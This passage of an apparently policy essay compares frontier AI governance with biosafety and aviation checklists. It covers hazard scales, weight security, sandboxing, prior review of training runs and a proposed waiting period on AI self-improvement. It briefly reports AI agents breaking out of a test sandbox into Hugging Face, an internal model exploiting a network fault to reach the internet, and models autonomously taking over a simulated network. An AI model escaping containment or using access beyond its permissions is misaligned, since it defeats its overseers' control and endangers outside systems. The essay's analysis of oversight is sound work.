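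OpenAI's scale, the Preparedness Framework, has had two main levels since April 2025. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model rated Critical could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It rates models separately for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-improvement. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical one also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, for example, a model would be rated Critical if it could plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

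In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published evidence on that rating in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The institute had built a simulated company network, hardened it and left no deliberate way in. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, which an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The institute said its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off and a setup error had given them extra access at the start. Even so, it provided an outside check that most developers' ratings lack.

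Other developers have adopted similar frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares twelve of them, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Their shared elements include thresholds at which an ability becomes dangerous, security for the model's weights, and limits on how people can use the model. The approach has partial official backing in Europe, where companies that follow the EU's code of practice must define their own tiers of risk. METR (2025) also published a sample framework that follows the code and has a section for the tiers, but warned that it does not believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels.

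### The proposal for a government hazard scale

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal that appeared in November, would transfer the job of setting AI hazard levels to federal agencies. The copy hosted by The Washington Sun, a news outlet, lists no sponsor. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would set the levels with the Department of Energy's national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each would have its own required safeguards. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months, along with an implementation plan.

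The rest of the plan depends on the scale. Federal examiners inside the companies would check whether each model's safeguards matched its hazard level, and suppliers of AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would face penalties for concealing serious risks. According to the proposal, the scale should come first because without it regulators cannot set requirements, examiners have nothing to enforce and courts have more trouble deciding who is liable.

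It cites two models, biosafety levels and the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities. The nuclear version works by arithmetic. Officials publish a threshold quantity for each radioactive material, divide the amount on site by that threshold, and add up the results:

*q*₁/*T*₁ + *q*₂/*T*₂ + … ≥ 1

Here *q* is the amount of a material and *T* is its threshold. A facility with 50 per cent of the threshold amount of one material and 60 per cent of another's scores 1.1, which puts it in the category. An inspector can check the result by measuring the materials on site. For AI, the closest equivalent is computing power, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

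Six months is very little time to find something better. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, pointed out that the main requirements in OpenAI's plan for federal rules, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), relied on methods that did not yet exist. These included ways to measure loss of control and the point at which AI begins to speed up its own development. The institute expected developing them to take several years. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) likewise described the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI as young. Both organisations were discussing other proposals, but agencies writing a hazard scale would need the same measurements.

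Some of the three dangers on the proposed scale are harder to grade than others. The British test shows that government specialists can already tell models apart by how well the models break into networks. For biological and nuclear weapons, officials have secret knowledge that companies lack about which steps are hardest for an attacker. No comparable test exists for loss of control. In six months, the agencies could perhaps publish usable levels for cyberattacks and provisional ones for weapons, but a level for loss of control would be little more than a placeholder.

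The June executive order that created the voluntary federal review scheme also set up classified benchmarks for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" (Coleman, 2026, *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*). In October, the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing those models, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Secrecy has some advantages, since developers can't train a model to pass a test they have never seen, and the questions might be useful to an attacker. But a classified scale gives customers and smaller developers much less information than the biosafety manual, which anyone can read to see which barriers a level requires.

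### Where the biological scale fits AI and where it doesn't

A laboratory that orders a sample of Ebola virus can look up its risk group on a list and have the right suits ready before staff open the package. A developer has no such list for a new model. By the time tests reveal the model's abilities, its weights have existed for weeks or months, and a thief could have copied them at any point. This makes it hard to apply OpenAI's rule that a Critical model needs safeguards during development, because the tests that would confirm the rating come late in development.

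Biology has faced the same uncertainty, which is why the Asilomar scheme is in some ways a better guide for AI than the modern manual. The scientists at Asilomar didn't know how dangerous the new organisms would be, so they began with strict containment and planned to relax it as they learned more. A rule for AI could similarly give each new model a provisional level before training, at least as high as that of the developer's best existing model, and allow a lower one only after testing. Anthropic did something close to this with Claude Opus 4. The drawback is that evidence of safety is harder to obtain for a model. Biologists could check whether their altered bacteria survived outside the laboratory, but a model that fails a dangerous task may succeed next month with better instructions or more computing time. The level would have to be reviewed after every significant change to the model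 or the tools it can use.

The distinction between risk groups and biosafety levels carries over well to AI. A model's abilities are like a risk group, and the same model can need different safeguards depending on its use. A model that answers questions behind a filter poses less danger than the same model running as an agent on the open internet with access to a company's passwords. The November proposal calls for stronger protections for riskier models. If the agencies assigned one level per model, they would repeat the mistake that led the WHO to rewrite its manual. They could instead rate each combination of model and use.

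Containing a model starts with securing its weights. A thief can copy them without the owner noticing, whereas a stolen vial of a pathogen would be missing from the freezer. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, proposes five security levels matched to increasingly capable attackers, from amateurs to the most capable state agencies. The higher levels are expensive and slow a developer's own research.

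One of the simpler barriers, which Anthropic introduced with ASL-3, limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Suppose a model has 500 billion weights of two bytes each, or a trillion bytes in total. At a million bytes a second, a thief would need about eleven and a half days to copy them all, which gives the security staff time to notice. The limit helps much less if an insider can switch it off or carry out a disk.

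Unlike a virus, an AI agent can have a task to complete, and it may try one route after another until something works, including routes that its developer never considered. Developers test agents in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be closed off from other systems. Sandboxing failed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded by seeking to add language on containment to a House bill. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists enforceable containment and controls on training and internal deployment among the gaps in the country's rules.

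People or other models therefore need to test a sandbox by actively trying to get out of it. Laboratories can check a room with a pressure gauge and a smoke test because air behaves the same way every time. But a sandbox that held last year's model may not hold this year's, so its approval should lapse when a more capable model is put inside. The drains at Pirbright are also a warning for AI developers, who rent computers from cloud companies, share systems with contractors and give agents access to outside services. Each of these connections needs an owner responsible for securing it.

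Containment can't help once a developer has published a model's weights. The biosafety levels have no equivalent step, since a level 4 laboratory is meant to keep the organism inside. The nearest comparison is the deliberate release of a living organism into the environment. An open-weight model's hazard level should therefore reflect what it could do with every safeguard removed and after further training by someone hostile, because users can do both. The level should also include a margin, because the developer can't tighten containment if somebody later finds a way to make the model more dangerous. The Commons committee listed the lack of stronger safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap.

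### Who should set the levels

Developers know their models best and can revise a scale in weeks. But they also pay for the safeguards and lose sales when a high rating delays a product. Competition adds to the pressure to relax safeguards. A laboratory can't move anthrax to level 2 just because another laboratory has done so, but OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first announce the change publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

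Companies' safety practices also vary widely in quality. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, Anthropic received the highest overall grade and OpenAI led on risk assessment, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. xAI fell from fourth place in the previous edition to seventh. The grades are the opinions of reviewers chosen by an organisation that campaigns for regulation, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. Still, hazard levels that companies set for themselves offer little protection against the companies that take them least seriously.

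In September the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others signed a letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They asked Congress to give the government, not AI companies, the power to set binding safety standards. They argued that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which unreleased models escaped control, and that transparency without binding standards would keep falling short.

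A government scale would make ratings comparable and take the decision away from the people who profit from a low rating. But it could go out of date quickly, and officials have conflicts of interest too. At Pirbright, the ministry that licensed and inspected the site was also a major customer of the institute there. An official review afterwards recommended that the ministry hand over the inspections, and the Health and Safety Executive took them on. An American agency that bought AI models for military use while rating their danger would have a similar conflict, and the November proposal gives the defence and intelligence agencies a part in setting the levels.

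Bills in the House take a middle course. Under the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft summarised by Rep. Trahan's office, developers would write their own frameworks, and licensed outside auditors would judge whether these achieved "acceptable levels" of protection against catastrophe. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, defines a similar phrase as its first term. Officials would not have to write a complete scale in advance, but two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same safeguards unless they share a common standard.

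In biosafety, federal agencies publish the containment levels and the barriers for each. The laboratory assesses its own project and proposes a level, and a reviewer can demand a higher one. RAND studied seven security regimes, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, for lessons that might apply to AI developers, and found that they similarly relied on common standards. Federal agencies ran some of these regimes, and industry consortia ran others.

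The same division of responsibilities would suit frontier AI. Government specialists would define the levels and the minimum safeguards, starting with cyberattacks, for which they already have working tests. Developers would propose a level for each model and use, and an outside examiner with access to the model could raise that level. The threat of losing federal grants, which backs the biosafety system, would not work on AI developers, so Congress would have to authorize another penalty, such as stopping a model's training or use until its safeguards match its level.

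## Reviewing dangerous work before it starts

In biotechnology, reviewers assess some experiments before they begin, as well as products before they go on sale. Reviewing a new vaccine before any patient receives it can protect the public, because the vaccine can do them little harm until then. But a modified virus can be dangerous as soon as it exists, and the first person it infects may be the technician who grows it. A reviewer can decide before an experiment starts that nobody should do it, whereas biosafety levels only set out how to do the work safely.

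### How a biosafety committee works

An American institution that takes NIH money for genetic engineering must have an institutional biosafety committee. The committee reviews all such work at the institution, including projects with other funding. It has at least five members, who together must understand the techniques and the risks. At least two must have no other tie to the institution, so that they can represent the surrounding community's interests in health and the environment. If the institution works at biosafety level 3 or 4, the committee must also include a biosafety officer.

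The scientist in charge of a project files a registration document that lists the source of the DNA, what the inserted genes do, the organism that will carry them and the proposed containment. Committee members compare the proposal with the NIH Guidelines and look at the laboratory's facilities, procedures and training. They can approve the work, demand changes or stricter containment, or refuse.

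Many routine experiments are exempt, and others need only a notice filed on the day work starts. Experiments with disease-causing organisms generally need the committee's approval first. A few also need federal approval, such as those that give a microbe resistance to a drug doctors use against it.

The NIH registers each committee, receives yearly updates on its membership and collects reports of serious accidents, but it doesn't re-examine most decisions. In August 2026 it published a draft policy (NIH 2026) that would let a single member approve some low-risk work on the committee's behalf. Committees currently need the NIH's permission to lower the containment of any project, but under the draft they would need it only for first requests involving organisms in risk groups 3 and 4. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) says the policy would also cover all biohazards, not only genetic engineering.

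Local committees can review many projects cheaply, and their members know the building and the people. But most members work for an institution that wants the grant. Nobody has measured how many accidents the committees prevent.

### Rules on dangerous pathogen research since 1974

In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. No law backed the request, but as far as anyone knows, scientists complied until the Asilomar conference seven months later. The field was small, the letter described the experiments precisely, and scientists expected the halt to be short.

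Later rules lacked those advantages. In 2011 two teams with NIH funding, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. The main argument over the risks began only after the teams had finished the work and submitted their papers to journals. The US government responded with policies in 2012 and 2014 that covered seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents and toxins. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, it also paused funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later allowed ten of them to continue.

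A review system replaced the pause in 2017. A panel at the health department would examine any project "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen. The funding agency chose which projects to send to the panel, and it sent only a handful in the first few years.

An experiment at Boston University in 2022 exposed several gaps in the review of dangerous research. Researchers put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto the original strain of the COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80 per cent of the infected mice, while Omicron itself killed none and the original strain killed all of them. Whether the team had made a virus more dangerous depended on which parent strain it was compared with. The university's biosafety committee had approved the work, but the NIH institute that funded the laboratory learned of it from the press. The university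 said it had no duty to report the experiment because the institute's grants had not paid for it directly.

A broader policy from May 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more harmful, and called for a new policy within 120 days. Reason (2025) reported in September that the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy. Some specialists complained of a policy vacuum, but a writer at Biosafety Now dismissed the complaint as nonsense. The new policy came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

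In that policy, the United States Government (2026) banned federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it evade immunity and recreating an extinct one. Before applying for funding, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the project meets the definition. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the institution helps prepare a risk assessment, and a single federal board reviews the project's risks and benefits and the scientists' plans to ensure that no banned research takes place. The board aims to give its recommendation within 90 days.

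The policy's wording is still vague. The government deliberately replaced a list of pathogens with a judgment about risk, and its examples of societal harm include both overwhelmed hospitals and losses in tourism and fishing. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who favours stricter controls, says agencies could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". ASM (2026), formerly the American Society for Microbiology, argues that the broad definitions could shut down research the country needs for future outbreaks. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reports that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

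Scientists also still make the first judgment about their own work. The new policy improves on 2017 by adding some checks. Funding agencies must review every statement, and a false one can cost a scientist or an institution federal research money for up to five years. The federal board may also audit negative statements, but only up to a quarter of them each year, which leaves at least three-quarters to the agencies.

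The policy still leaves out most privately funded research. Universities that take federal money must report their privately funded work of this kind once a year, but institutions with no federal money are only encouraged to follow equivalent procedures. According to the policy, closing this gap requires new legislation. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that a working group will consider how to close it. The ban also exempts purely computational research, unless it involves certain foreign bodies. Instead, a federal group will monitor the use of AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

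### Controlling who gets the materials

The United States also has controls that apply whether or not the work is funded by a grant. The Federal Select Agent Program covers about 60 dangerous agents and toxins, including Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium. Anyone who wants to hold one must register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture. The FBI checks each person who will have access, and inspectors visit the laboratory. Officials must approve a transfer before it happens, and breaking the program's rules can be a crime.

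Regulators have used these powers. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from bacteria that were then on the list, and the university failed to report it. The CDC stopped all the university's select-agent research the following year, and the university paid a $1 million penalty. But a list has limits. This one exempted dead spores, and Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, sent live anthrax to scores of laboratories over about a decade because its staff believed they had killed the spores.

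Scientists can also build some viruses from DNA they order by post. Many DNA suppliers compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Screening began as a voluntary practice, so its quality varies. In 2023 a team led by Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered lightly disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped the DNA. A buyer can also split an order between companies so that no company sees the whole sequence.

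AI developers have begun to use both methods. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos resembles select-agent registration, except that the company itself chose who could use the model. Developers also use misuse classifiers to check requests and answers for dangerous content, much as DNA suppliers screen orders. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers were not yet good enough, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

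Like DNA screening, the classifiers can miss a dangerous project if a user splits it into harmless-looking questions and sends them from several accounts or to several companies. DNA suppliers could catch split orders by sharing records, and AI developers could share records of suspicious accounts, although both would have to protect customers' privacy. Neither control covers internal deployment.

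### Which AI work needs prior review

An AI model can also do harm before release. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) describes how one of OpenAI's internal models exploited a network fault in September to reach the internet. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its safeguards. A regulator who waited until just before release to examine models would have been too late to prevent this incident or July's break-in at Hugging Face.

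Three acts are the strongest candidates for review in advance:

| Act | What could go wrong | When review would happen | What the reviewer would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large training run | Theft of the weights, or an agent escaping its training environment | Before the run starts, based on planned computing power | Forecasts of the model's abilities; tests of security and isolation |
| Internal deployment | A model with access to company systems acts without permission | Before staff outside the testing team use it | Test results; a list of the systems it can reach; the monitoring plan |
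| Using a model to build its successor | Hidden faults pass to the next model, or research moves faster than people can check it | Before the model gets access to training code and experiments | Evidence that it does not sabotage research; rules for human checks |

Before a training run, a reviewer can judge the building's physical security better than they can judge the model, which doesn't exist yet. Test results are available by the time of internal deployment, so the fuller review should happen then. California currently asks large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but no official has to approve that use.

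Biosafety committees have to be local because thousands of laboratories do genetic engineering. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so one federal body could review every major training run and every new internal deployment. It could still sort work by risk, as the NIH does, so that a small update might need only a notice while a much more capable model would need approval first. To avoid the gap in the pathogen rules, a statute should require this review of any company that trains a frontier model, regardless of who funds the work.

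Lorica supports testing internal models before they help develop their successors, but asks who would set the criteria and doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough. He is less persuaded by proposals to require three to nine months of public use first. The public doesn't have access to a company's research tools and training systems, so public use may reveal little about the danger of giving a model that access.

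### Amodei's outline for legislation

The most detailed proposal from the head of a frontier developer covers all three acts. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a federal law:

1. A company would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or deploying one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or organisations they license would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or an internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk.
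3. Embedded evaluators would check the company's safety practices from inside.
4. A model with significantly greater abilities could not help improve future models until a waiting period had passed. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.
5. A company could not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of ability unless its safety and security had improved to match.

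The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Under further conditions quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), states could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that obeyed the federal law could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Amodei rejects a general pause in AI development as neither feasible nor desirable. For the fifth principle, he also considered capping the computing power used for AI research, but preferred blocking unsafe models because that rewards companies for making progress on safety.

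Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version of the wait. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that safety and security work is exempt and that Amodei calls the company's measures experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic also postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest.

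### What a 90-day wait would do

A wait of 90 days doesn't delay the next model by 90 days, because researchers can carry on with the previous model's help. Suppose a developer could build its next model in 182 days, about six months, if its newest model helped from the first day. Let *r* be the speed of research with the older model, as a fraction of the speed with the newest. During a wait of *W* days, the developer completes only *r* × *W* days' worth of work, so the total time becomes:

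*T* = 182 + *W* × (1 − *r*)

The following table gives the length of the whole cycle in days:

| Speed with the older model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 185 | 194 | 200 |
| 50 per cent | 189 | 212 | 227 |
| 25 per cent | 193 | 227 | 250 |

Some evidence suggests which row is closest to the present. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports a finding by METR that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If taking away all AI help would roughly halve the speed, taking away only the newest model should slow development less, so development with the older model would probably run at more than 50 per cent of full speed. If so, a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen a six-month cycle by less than 30 to 45 days.

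The same rule would delay ordinary development only a little, but it would have a much greater effect if AI began to build its successors quickly, which is the runaway case it is meant to prevent. Suppose a new model could produce the next one in 30 days, while the older model would need 120. If only the older model could do this work during the wait, a 60-day wait would stretch the cycle from 30 days to 75, and a 90-day wait to about 98.

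Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a more elaborate forecasting model. If the 60-to-90-day rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version, if it continued throughout, would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week postponement of pretraining would add only two or three days of delay, because other research would continue in the meantime. These estimates have wide margins of error, but they agree with the simple calculation that the delay would be modest.

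A waiting period improves safety only if somebody uses the time. With only a waiting period, a developer could do nothing for 90 days and then proceed. The federal board for pathogen research also has about 90 days, but a researcher can't start until the board makes its recommendation and the agency agrees to fund the work. Amodei's second principle would let the government intervene during the developer's wait. A stronger rule would require the agency to approve the model's use in research before the wait could end.

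### Objections to the outline

Lorica points out that a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help create better AI models, needs an enforceable definition. It isn't obvious whether the term covers a coding agent that improves one part of the training software, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. Such help is already routine. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025.

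Amodei accepts that self-improvement is a spectrum and offers the waiting period as a way to draw a line without settling the definition. But somebody must still decide when a model's abilities are "significantly greater", and a developer could try to escape the rule by making many small improvements. The exemption for safety research in Anthropic's version is also hard to apply, because a method that makes a model follow instructions better can also make it more useful. Researchers would classify their own work, as they do under the pathogen rules.

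Drafters could reduce the problem by restricting what the new model can access instead of what it is used for. During the wait, it would have no access to the company's training code or main computing clusters, except for safety projects that outside evaluators had approved. Logs would show whether staff had followed the rule. The Select Agent Program also restricts access, since an inspector can check who entered a room more easily than why they entered.

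Foreign competition is harder to deal with. Parekh reports Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If each generation of American models were delayed by 30 to 45 days and Chinese models were not, a six-month lead would disappear after about four to six generations. That would take two to three years with six-month cycles, and less time with faster ones. Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and can slow Chinese developers, especially with tighter controls on chips. That argument supports a short wait better than one an agency keeps extending.

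Lifland concludes from the same lead that the United States should instead seek an international agreement, because making advanced AI safe will take many years and no domestic delay can be long enough. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that 14 days for each of six generations would gain only 84 days, and thinks Anthropic should stop whether or not its rivals do. Both criticisms depend on how much danger one expects, but they show that the waiting period can't replace the power to block a model, because a fault that nobody knows how to fix will still be there after 90 days.

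Other critics suspect Anthropic of writing rules that suit itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026) argued that every proposal in the essay benefited Anthropic, which already followed many of the practices it wanted the government to impose on others. The November outline partly addresses this criticism by exempting companies far from the frontier and letting the government stop Anthropic's own work. It would still favour companies that can afford evaluators and long safety assessments over a new rival that had just reached the frontier.

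Biologists also proposed the first limits on their own research, and the NIH, which funded much of that research, then wrote the rules. Industry involvement at the start is hard to avoid when so few outsiders understand the work, but Congress can prevent the same people from controlling the later decisions. The July pathogen policy requires the federal review board to provide its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report publicly each year on its recommendations. A reviewer of AI models would need the same duties, and enough government funding that it did not depend on fees from the companies whose models it could block.

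## Writing a release checklist that people use

Before releasing a frontier model, a developer's staff must complete many steps they already know how to do, such as confirming that they tested the final version and that the misuse filters work. They may still miss a step because the launch date is close or because each team assumes another has checked. Pilots' checklists address this kind of failure, in which competent people leave out a familiar step.

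### What changed after the Model 299 crash

Boeing seemed almost certain to win the Army's bomber contract until its Model 299 crashed in October 1935. Schamel recounts in *How the Pilot's Checklist Came About* that the plane had outclassed its rivals from Martin and Douglas in all the earlier evaluations, and that there was talk of an order for around 200 aircraft.

The lock that the crew forgot to release was a new kind. On earlier aircraft, according to a survivor's account published by the Air Force Historical Foundation, a piece of wood with a red streamer held each control surface still, and anyone walking past could see it. The Model 299 lacked that visible reminder because its locks were pins inside the surfaces, which a pilot released with his foot.

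According to Weber's *The 1935 plane crash that almost destroyed Boeing*, the Army gave its main order to Douglas but used a loophole to buy 13 of Boeing's bombers in January 1936. Army pilots wrote four short checklists for the aircraft, covering take-off, flight, before landing and after landing. The US Air Service already had checklists in 1920, but flying this aircraft involved too many steps for even an expert to rely on memory. Factories built more than 12,000 of the bombers, by then called B-17s, during the Second World War.

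### How a cockpit checklist works

US rules require airlines to give crews a checklist for each type of aircraft, so that nobody has to rely on memory. For decades there was little research on what makes a good checklist. Earl Wiener, a specialist in human error, acknowledged this when he testified about a 1987 crash in which the crew had misused a checklist. He and Asaf Degani then observed 42 crews on 72 flights and interviewed pilots from seven airlines. Their study, *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990), is still the best guide to the main design choices.

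The first choice is between two ways of using a list. In the do-and-verify method, pilots set up the aircraft from memory and then go through the list to confirm the most important items. One pilot reads an item aloud, both look at the control, and the other pilot states its position. The crew therefore has two chances to get each item right. In the read-and-do method, one pilot reads a step and the other carries it out. This is easier to follow in an unfamiliar situation, but if the pilot reading skips a line, nobody does that step.

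Airlines mostly use do-and-verify for normal flying. They usually use read-and-do for emergencies, because crews rarely face an engine fire and can't be expected to remember the whole procedure. Pilots also take emergency lists seriously because they rarely use them. Familiarity is a bigger problem for normal lists, which a short-haul pilot may use up to ten times a day. Many pilots told Degani and Wiener that the routine became a "sing-song" in which they answered from memory.

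The wording of the answers can help ensure that people actually check each item. One crew replied "checked and set" when the instruments still showed the speeds for their previous landing, and noticed the mistake only during the take-off run. Degani and Wiener recommend stating the actual value, such as "flaps 15", which takes no longer and is harder to say without looking.

A checklist can be too long or too short. One airline's list for the DC-9 had 81 items between engine start and take-off, and its pilots worried about poor discipline on short flights. Managers often add an item after a single mistake, and lawyers prefer to keep doubtful items. But people may also skip very short lists. Degani and Wiener saw two of six Boeing 757 crews skip the in-flight lists for an entire leg, and suspected that the lists were short enough for pilots to think they knew them by heart.

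A list also needs a pause point, a moment when the crew stops to use it. Degani and Wiener recommend finishing the taxi checklist near the gate, before the crew has to watch for other aircraft, and putting the most critical items first, before anyone can interrupt. On Delta Flight 1141, which crashed at Dallas in 1988, the flaps, panels that help the wings produce lift at low speed, came near the end of the list. The crew thought they were fourth in line for take-off, but the controller called them forward within seconds. They rushed the remaining items, and the first officer gave the expected answer for the flaps less than a second after the question, although the flaps were still retracted.

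### How checklists fail in normal use

A year earlier, Northwest Flight 255 had taken off from Detroit with its flaps retracted and crashed, killing 156 people. Northwest's crews usually completed the taxi checklist within a minute or two of leaving the gate. On this flight, new weather information and a check of runway data interrupted the crew. By the time the crew had dealt with both, the aircraft was well past the place where pilots normally began the list. The captain was supposed to call for each checklist, and the first officer was supposed to ask if he didn't. Neither did so for the lists after engine start. The automatic warning that should have sounded also failed.

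The same combination occurred in Madrid in August 2008, when Spanair Flight 5022 took off without its flaps set and the warning stayed silent. The crash killed 154 people. *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) also examines 27 major US accidents between 1987 and 2001 that were mainly due to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and the checklist did not catch it.

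Studying accidents can't show how often crews misuse checklists without harm. For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 ordinary flights from the cockpit and recorded every departure from procedure he could see. He counted 899, about 15 a flight, and 194 of them involved checklists. In nearly half of those 194, pilots either answered without looking at the item or used a do-and-verify list as if it were read-and-do, which removed one of their two chances to get it right.

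Crews caught only 18 per cent of deviations, and 14 per cent of those involving checklists. Most deviations were trivial, and Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews made errors in well under 1 per cent of the opportunities for error. In a sample of 31 flights, 89 per cent of deviations had no visible effect, but 9 per cent put the aircraft in an undesirable state, such as the wrong speed or an unstable approach. The counts depend on one observer's judgment, and the pilots knew he was there. Still, these were experienced crews at established airlines, and their checks caught far fewer mistakes than the industry generally assumed.

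### Letting a junior member stop the flight

A checklist gives a first officer grounds to object, but the objection only helps if the captain listens. In December 1978, United Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, while its captain dealt with a landing-gear problem. The rest of the crew knew that fuel was running low but didn't warn him forcefully enough. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The NTSB recommended training captains to involve their crews and training other crew members to be more assertive.

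This training became known as crew resource management (CRM). Crews practise dividing up the work, sharing information and challenging mistakes, often in a simulator. Many airlines also let either pilot call off a landing and require the other to comply at once. CRM helps the checklist work, because a second person's check does little good if that person stays silent about a mistake.

In a 2001 review of 58 accounts of CRM training, Eduardo Salas and colleagues found that it generally improved what crews learned and how they behaved, but they couldn't establish whether it made flying safer. Rank still seems to matter. Dismukes and Berman found that monitoring captains caught 27.9 per cent of the other pilot's deviations, while monitoring first officers caught 12.1 per cent. Captains' greater experience may explain part of the gap, but in Degani and Wiener's study the first officers said nothing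 when the 757 captains skipped their checklists.

An evaluator who finds a problem two days before a model's launch is in much the same position as a first officer, and commercial pressure makes speaking up harder. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing more than 180 people. An operations manager had earlier told staff to pressure their first officer if he wasn't moving fast enough.

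An AI developer could give each person who answers a checklist item the right to halt the release, and let only someone outside the product team lift the halt. That person's pay shouldn't depend on the launch date. A regulator could ask how often staff had used the right and what happened to them afterwards. If nobody had halted a release in several years of fast releases, staff might not be able to use the right in practice.

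### What a second check is worth

Even a small error rate adds up over a list. A handbook of human error in nuclear power plants, cited by Degani and Wiener, estimates that people miss about one item in 100 on a list with nowhere to tick off completed items. If each of 12 steps has a 1 per cent chance of being missed, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one omission is:

1 − 0.99¹² = 11.4 per cent

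On an 81-item list, the chance of missing at least one item would be 56 per cent. Adding boxes to tick lowers the handbook's estimate to three misses per 1,000 items, which reduces the risk over 12 steps to 3.5 per cent.

Now suppose that a second person catches 90 per cent of the misses. The chance that both people miss a given step falls to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of an omission somewhere in the 12 steps falls to about 1.2 per cent. This assumes that the second person's mistakes have nothing to do with the first's. If a share *s* of the first person's misses comes from a mistake that both people make, the second check can catch only the rest. For each step, the chance of a miss that survives both checks is:

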